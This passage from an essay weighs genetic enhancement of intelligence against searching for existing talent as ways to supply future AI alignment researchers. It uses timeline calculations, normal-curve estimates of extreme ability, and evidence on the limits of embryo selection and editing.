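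That shift would favour exceptional people over competent ones, which would strengthen the case for both finding talent and creating it. It would also let mentors give newcomers more independence, since AI systems could help with programming and routine mistakes. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humans can't hand the hardest parts of alignment to an AI, automated research makes the people who judge the work more important without shortening the time it takes to train them.

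### The case for investing in a slow method

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost totally useless if AGI arrived within 15 years, but he argues that nobody should be confident it will. He thinks today's AI systems get most of their abilities from copying what humans have written, and that they still learn less efficiently than people and produce fewer new ideas. If he is right, rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't show that researchers already have the ideas they need for AGI. AI systems that developed good new concepts for themselves would be stronger evidence against his view than systems that succeeded at research by copying human work.

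His main argument works even for someone who thinks AGI will probably come soon. Suppose that in every year there is a 5 percent chance that AGI arrives, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't come after *t* years is 0.95^*t*. Now suppose that work on enhancement would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived in those ten years:

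0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 0.129 − 0.077 = 0.052

If AGI without a solution would be fatal, that reduces the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. With a 10 percent chance each year, the reduction is about 1 point. Even 1 point would be worth a great deal of money if the stakes are as high as he believes.

The calculation shows why a late benefit can still matter, but its most important assumption is that enhancement would bring safety forward by ten years. The benefit would be much smaller if the gain were only one year, and there might be none if alignment proved too hard for enhanced people as well.

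The same reasoning can show how much of a disadvantage the delay is. The table gives the chance that AGI has not arrived by the year each group is ready for supervised research, counting from 2027.

| Group | Year ready | At 5 percent a year | At 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with technical degrees | 2028 | 95% | 90% |
| Scholars aged 18 | 2030 | 86% | 73% |
| Children aged 11 | 2037 | 60% | 35% |
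| Children from embryos selected in 2027 | 2049 | 32% | 10% |
| Children born in 2038 after stronger methods | 2059 | 19% | 3% |

At 5 percent a year, a scholar is about 2.6 times as likely as a selected embryo to be ready in time, and about 4.4 times as likely as a child born with stronger methods. These advantages are modest enough that the delay alone would not be a good reason to reject enhancement if one researcher with a greatly enhanced mind could do what ten scholars could not. At 10 percent a year, the ratios rise to about 7 and 21, and scholars would also do more years of work before the others were ready.

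Long timelines help an early talent search for the same reason, because they give Nasrin time to go to secondary school, find out that research exists and become good at it. The objection that an investment in an eleven-year-old will be outdated by 2037 applies even more to an embryo, which would take longer to become a researcher. At either yearly risk, Nasrin is more likely to be ready in time than a child from an embryo selected in the same year, and searching for her needs no new biology.

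Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement deserves money because so few people work on it. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety or the third to speed up enhancement. The same argument supports an early search for talent, if its aim is to find future alignment researchers, because Atlas has closed and BIG selects people who already have medals. It gives less support to another scholarship for gold medallists, because universities and trading firms already compete for them.

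The prospect of much cleverer humans might make people less willing to gamble on AGI, even before any enhanced child had grown up. An early search for talent lacks this possible benefit of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen himself presumes that the effect would not be very large, partly because many AI developers also want money or status.

A long halt to AI development, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares call for, would change the comparison more. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause is wasted unless people use it to work on a lasting solution. Temur and the BIG scholars could start that work in the first few years. If the halt lasted until 2060, their head start would matter much less, and the choice between the two proposals would depend mainly on whether enhanced people could solve problems that Temur and Nasrin could not.

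## Could existing people be as able as enhanced ones?

The world has 8.2 billion people, so many of them should have even very rare levels of ability. The table applies the normal curve to the world's population and to two hypothetical groups of 1,000 enhanced children. One group averages 3 standard deviations (SDs) above today's population and the other averages 6. Ability varies as much within each group as it does among people today.

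| Ability above | People alive today | Of 1,000 children averaging +3 SD | Of 1,000 children averaging +6 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 SD (IQ 145) | 11 million | 500 | 999 |
| +4 SD (IQ 160) | 260,000 | 159 | 977 |
| +5 SD (IQ 175) | 2,350 | 23 | 841 |
| +6 SD (IQ 190) | 8 | 1 or 2 | 500 |
| +7 SD (IQ 205) | probably none | probably none | 159 |

Suppose a donor wants people above +4 SD. The first group of children contains about 159, and a search would match that by finding 0.06 percent of the 260,000 who already exist. Many of them are too old or too young to start a research career. If one in six is aged 15 to 24, the search would need to find 159 out of about 43,000, still under 0.4 percent.

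The search gets harder as the standard rises. To match the number of people above +5 SD in the first group, a search would have to find about 1 percent of the existing people who qualify. To match the number above +6 SD, it would have to find about one in six, which means one or two particular people among 8.2 billion, and nobody knows how to do that. A search could not match the second group, because half of its members are above +6 SD.

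The number of enhanced children also matters. If a million families had children averaging +3 SD, about 1,350 of those children would be above +6 SD, compared with eight people in the world today. Searching for existing talent therefore competes well with mild, small-scale enhancement, but it can't replace strong enhancement, if that is possible.

Even the "mild" gain of 3 SDs is 45 IQ points, more than six times the gain Nucleus's figures imply for choosing among ten embryos. With a gain of 7 points, only about 1 child in 4,900 would be above +4 SD, so a group of 1,000 would most likely contain none.

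### How far to trust the curve

Test-makers design IQ scores to follow a normal curve, so the scores can't prove that ability follows one. Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and reasoning, points out that an IQ score is a weighted average of results on several tasks. Averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal curve whatever the quantities are.

In a 1963 paper reproduced on the website abelard, the British psychologist Cyril Burt argued that the normal curve badly underestimates the number of gifted people. He fitted a curve with longer tails to the scores of 4,523 schoolchildren and calculated that 77 people in a million have an IQ of 175 or more. Burt gave the normal curve's figure as 3 or 4 in a million, but with an SD of 15 points it is only about 0.3. At his rate, about 630,000 people alive today would be above +5 SD instead of 2,350, which would make a search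 for them far more attractive.

It would be unwise to count on them. Burt was extending his curve beyond his data, since even at his rate a sample of that size would probably contain nobody with an IQ of 175. After his death, other psychologists accused him of inventing data in his studies of twins, which his defenders dispute. Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013), in *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected*, checked ten large, representative datasets. Most contained about as many gifted people as the normal curve predicts, or fewer. But "gifted" usually means the top few percent, so these results are better evidence about +2 SD than about +5 SD.

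Tests are also unreliable at the extremes because their makers have so few people at those levels to try them on. According to abelard, the makers of one edition of the Stanford–Binet, a leading IQ test, set its scale using 2,904 people. The chance that a sample of that size includes anyone above +4 SD is less than one in ten. Schools can partly solve this problem by giving gifted children tests designed for older pupils. Warne (2012), in *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*, found that educators do this partly to raise the maximum score and improve reliability. This doesn't work for brilliant adults, because no older age group has a test that would be hard enough for them.

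People with very high test scores are, on average, less able than their scores suggest, because luck raised some of those scores. If a tenth of the variation in scores is measurement error, people who score +4 SD have an average true ability of about +3.6 SD. Testing people again can reduce this error. Enhancement has a similar difficulty, since geneticists learn which genes matter from the test scores of mostly ordinary people. They have almost no data on what distinguishes someone at +6 SD from someone at +5 SD.

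The figure of 260,000 also assumes that people everywhere had upbringings as good as those of the people used to set the IQ scale. If deprivation had lowered everyone's IQ by 10 points, only about 12,500 people would be above +4 SD. If it had lowered IQ by 10 points in only half the world's people, about 136,000 would be. The second case is more realistic, because lead, malnutrition and bad schools do not affect everyone. In either case, a search could still match the 159 children by recovering under 2 percent of the people above +4 SD.

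There is some evidence that circumstances also affect the very able. *Studying Intellectual Outliers*, which reviews 30 years of data on people in the top 5 percent, reports that their scores have risen about as fast as those of average people. The ratio of men to women among extremely high scorers in maths has also fallen sharply. Genes are unlikely to explain either change. A girl like Nasrin may therefore lose some of her potential before anyone tests her, and finding her at eighteen could not fully restore it.

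Research also takes more than a high IQ. Suppose a great alignment researcher must be above +4 SD in intelligence and in the top tenth of people for both persistence and originality. If these traits are independent, about 2,600 people alive today would qualify, compared with about ten of the 1,000 children averaging +6 SD. A talent scout can also see whether a twenty-year-old finishes what she starts, while a clinic choosing an embryo can predict persistence only weakly from its genes.

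### Can geneticists raise intelligence by several standard deviations?

Choosing among a couple's embryos can't produce gains of this size. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a gain of just one SD would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple. If Nucleus's genetic score is as good as the company claims, about 1,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than a couple could produce.

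Better scores would help, but estimates differ on how much better they can get. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calculates that selecting from ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points even with the best possible score of the present kind. He bases this on a study of siblings in which common genetic variants accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in IQ. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo selection* puts the limit at 9 points, using estimates from the wider population that these variants account for 33 percent.

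Comparing siblings removes the influence of family advantages that go along with certain genes, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure. But Lee and Morris (2025) cite a study in which a genetic score's effect on IQ within families was about 80 percent as large as its effect in the population, and a newer one that found the two kinds of heritability estimate surprisingly close. Nucleus's claim of about 7 points is above Gusev's limit. The company may be exaggerating, or the limit may be too low because, unlike Nucleus's figure, it isn't corrected for the unreliability of IQ tests.

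None of these figures comes near 45 points. Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over 50 years, though large effects could accumulate over generations. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says that repeating selection in a laboratory could in theory raise heritable traits by several standard deviations in a relatively short time.

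Benson-Tilsen has estimated what such methods might achieve. If scientists raise an embryo's genetic score by *s* standard deviations, and the score explains a share *R*² of the variation in IQ, the expected gain in SDs is:

gain = *s* × √*R*²

He takes *s* to be 10 and *R*² to be about one-ninth, a little less than the 12 percent that he says existing scores explain. The gain is then 10 × 1/3, or 3.3 SDs, about 50 IQ points. This is close to the mild case in the table. An average of +6 SD would need a much better score or an *s* of about 18. Starting with gifted parents would help. If both were at +3 SD, their children might average about +1.5 SD without any selection.

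The formula assumes that a relationship found among ordinary people still holds for combinations of genes that no human has ever had. Advocates often reply that breeders have changed farm animals enormously. Gusev answers that breeders choose fathers from a very large population, raise new generations quickly and control the animals' environment. His answer is less convincing for repeated selection in a laboratory, which would be even quicker than breeding. But breeders see each generation grow up and can stop if the animals are sick, while in the laboratory several generations would pass before anyone saw a living child.

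Editing could in theory change some traits much faster than selection. Visscher and colleagues calculate that editing five places in the genome would lower LDL cholesterol by about five SDs. Cholesterol is unusually easy to change because a few rare variants have large protective effects. Ten edits would change blood pressure or blood sugar by only about one SD. Most variants change a trait by less than a hundredth of an SD, so if intelligence follows this pattern, a gain of 3 SDs would take at least 300 edits. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of variants may become technically possible in about 30 years. They did not model intelligence, and describe large changes in it only as "conceivable".

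Scientists would also have to know which variants to edit. A variant may be associated with IQ only because people tend to inherit it together with one that affects IQ. *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* notes that it now takes years to characterise a single causal variant thoroughly. If half of the edited variants had no effect, the average gain would fall from 3 SDs to 1.5, and the number of children above +4 SD would fall from 159 in 1,000 to about six.

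The edits would have side effects too. Gusev cites a genetic correlation of −0.25 between IQ and conscientiousness. Taken at face value, raising the genetic component of IQ by three standard deviations would lower that of conscientiousness by about 0.75 standard deviations, unless scientists selected for both. He also calculates that choosing among ten embryos for education, which would add about ten months of schooling, could make bipolar disorder 1.4 times as likely. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive at all.

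Other specialists are more sceptical. In *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), Carmi, Greely and Mitchell replied to the editing paper that the technology carries considerable risk and uncertain benefits. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose its use for at least ten more years. News outlets have since reported that scientists edited human embryos with "startling precision", but The Hastings Center's *Off Target* objects that the work had not been peer reviewed and that the coverage made editing look safer than the evidence supports.

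Visscher and colleagues mention a possible safeguard of allowing only combinations of protective variants that already occur in living people. Applied to intelligence, this rule would remove enhancement's main advantage over searching for existing talent, because clinics could produce more people like the ablest now alive but nobody more able.

### A few exceptional minds or many able ones?

A talent search can't supply people more able than anyone alive, but this matters only if alignment needs them. Benson-Tilsen thinks it probably does. He expects the work to involve philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available, so he wants to create many people at +7 SD. On the normal curve, about 1 person in 780 billion is that able, and far fewer than 780 billion people have ever lived.

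Some advocates think a single person like this could achieve more than a large group. They point to general relativity, which few physicists understood even after Einstein published it. A hundred good physicists working together in 1910 might have needed many more experiments to find it. If alignment is a similar problem, and researchers can't learn by experimenting on a superintelligence, adding more good researchers may not help. But Benson-Tilsen wants many such people, because one genius can work on only one thing at a time and might not choose alignment.

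But Einstein had help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and he could check his theory against the known orbit of Mercury. He was also an unenhanced human, born when the world had about 1.4 billion people, most of whom could not read. If that world produced an Einstein, today's may well contain several people with the same potential. Although a search can't find anyone "one or two steps beyond Einstein", it might find an unnoticed person at his level.

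A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose each of 159 people at +4 SD has a 1 percent chance of finding the crucial idea, and one person at +7 SD has a 50 percent chance. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of the 159 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^159 = 0.80

The group then does better than the genius. If each member's chance is only 0.1 percent, the group's chance falls to about 15 percent and the genius does better. If the idea is beyond people at +4 SD, a group of any size has zero chance. The formula would also overestimate the group's chance if its members all made the same mistake.

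Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. Among olympiad contestants, points on the hardest problems best predicted later achievement, so differences in ability still matter among very able people. This gives the advocates some support, but it doesn't show that there are important problems only someone at +7 SD could solve, because no study has included such a person.

The strongest reply to advocates of enhancement is that very few of the world's most able people have worked on alignment. Nobody has tested the ability of the field's 600 or so technical researchers, but if all of them were drawn at random from people above +3 SD, about 14 would be above +4 SD, out of 260,000 such people in the world. The chance that even one was above +5 SD would be roughly one in eight. Recruiting another 159 people above +4 SD would increase their number in the field more than tenfold.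 The field's failure so far to solve alignment is therefore weak evidence that existing people can't solve it.

An advocate could accept this and still say that 159 newcomers would fall for the same attractive wrong answers as the first 14. It would then matter to have several people at the highest level, because they could check one another. If only one person understood the solution, everyone else would have to trust her, much as they would have to trust an AI's answer. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* argues that people have at least some chance of telling a kind person from a sociopath. That would help them judge whether a genius was honest, but they still couldn't tell whether her solution was correct.

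The same page suggests that enhanced people might reduce the danger by designing better treaties, policies and professional rules for AI, even if they failed to solve alignment. This argument supports having more able people of any kind more than it supports enhancement. Diplomats have negotiated arms-control treaties without being smarter than Einstein, and someone from a poor country might know better than a genius from California what would persuade her government to sign.
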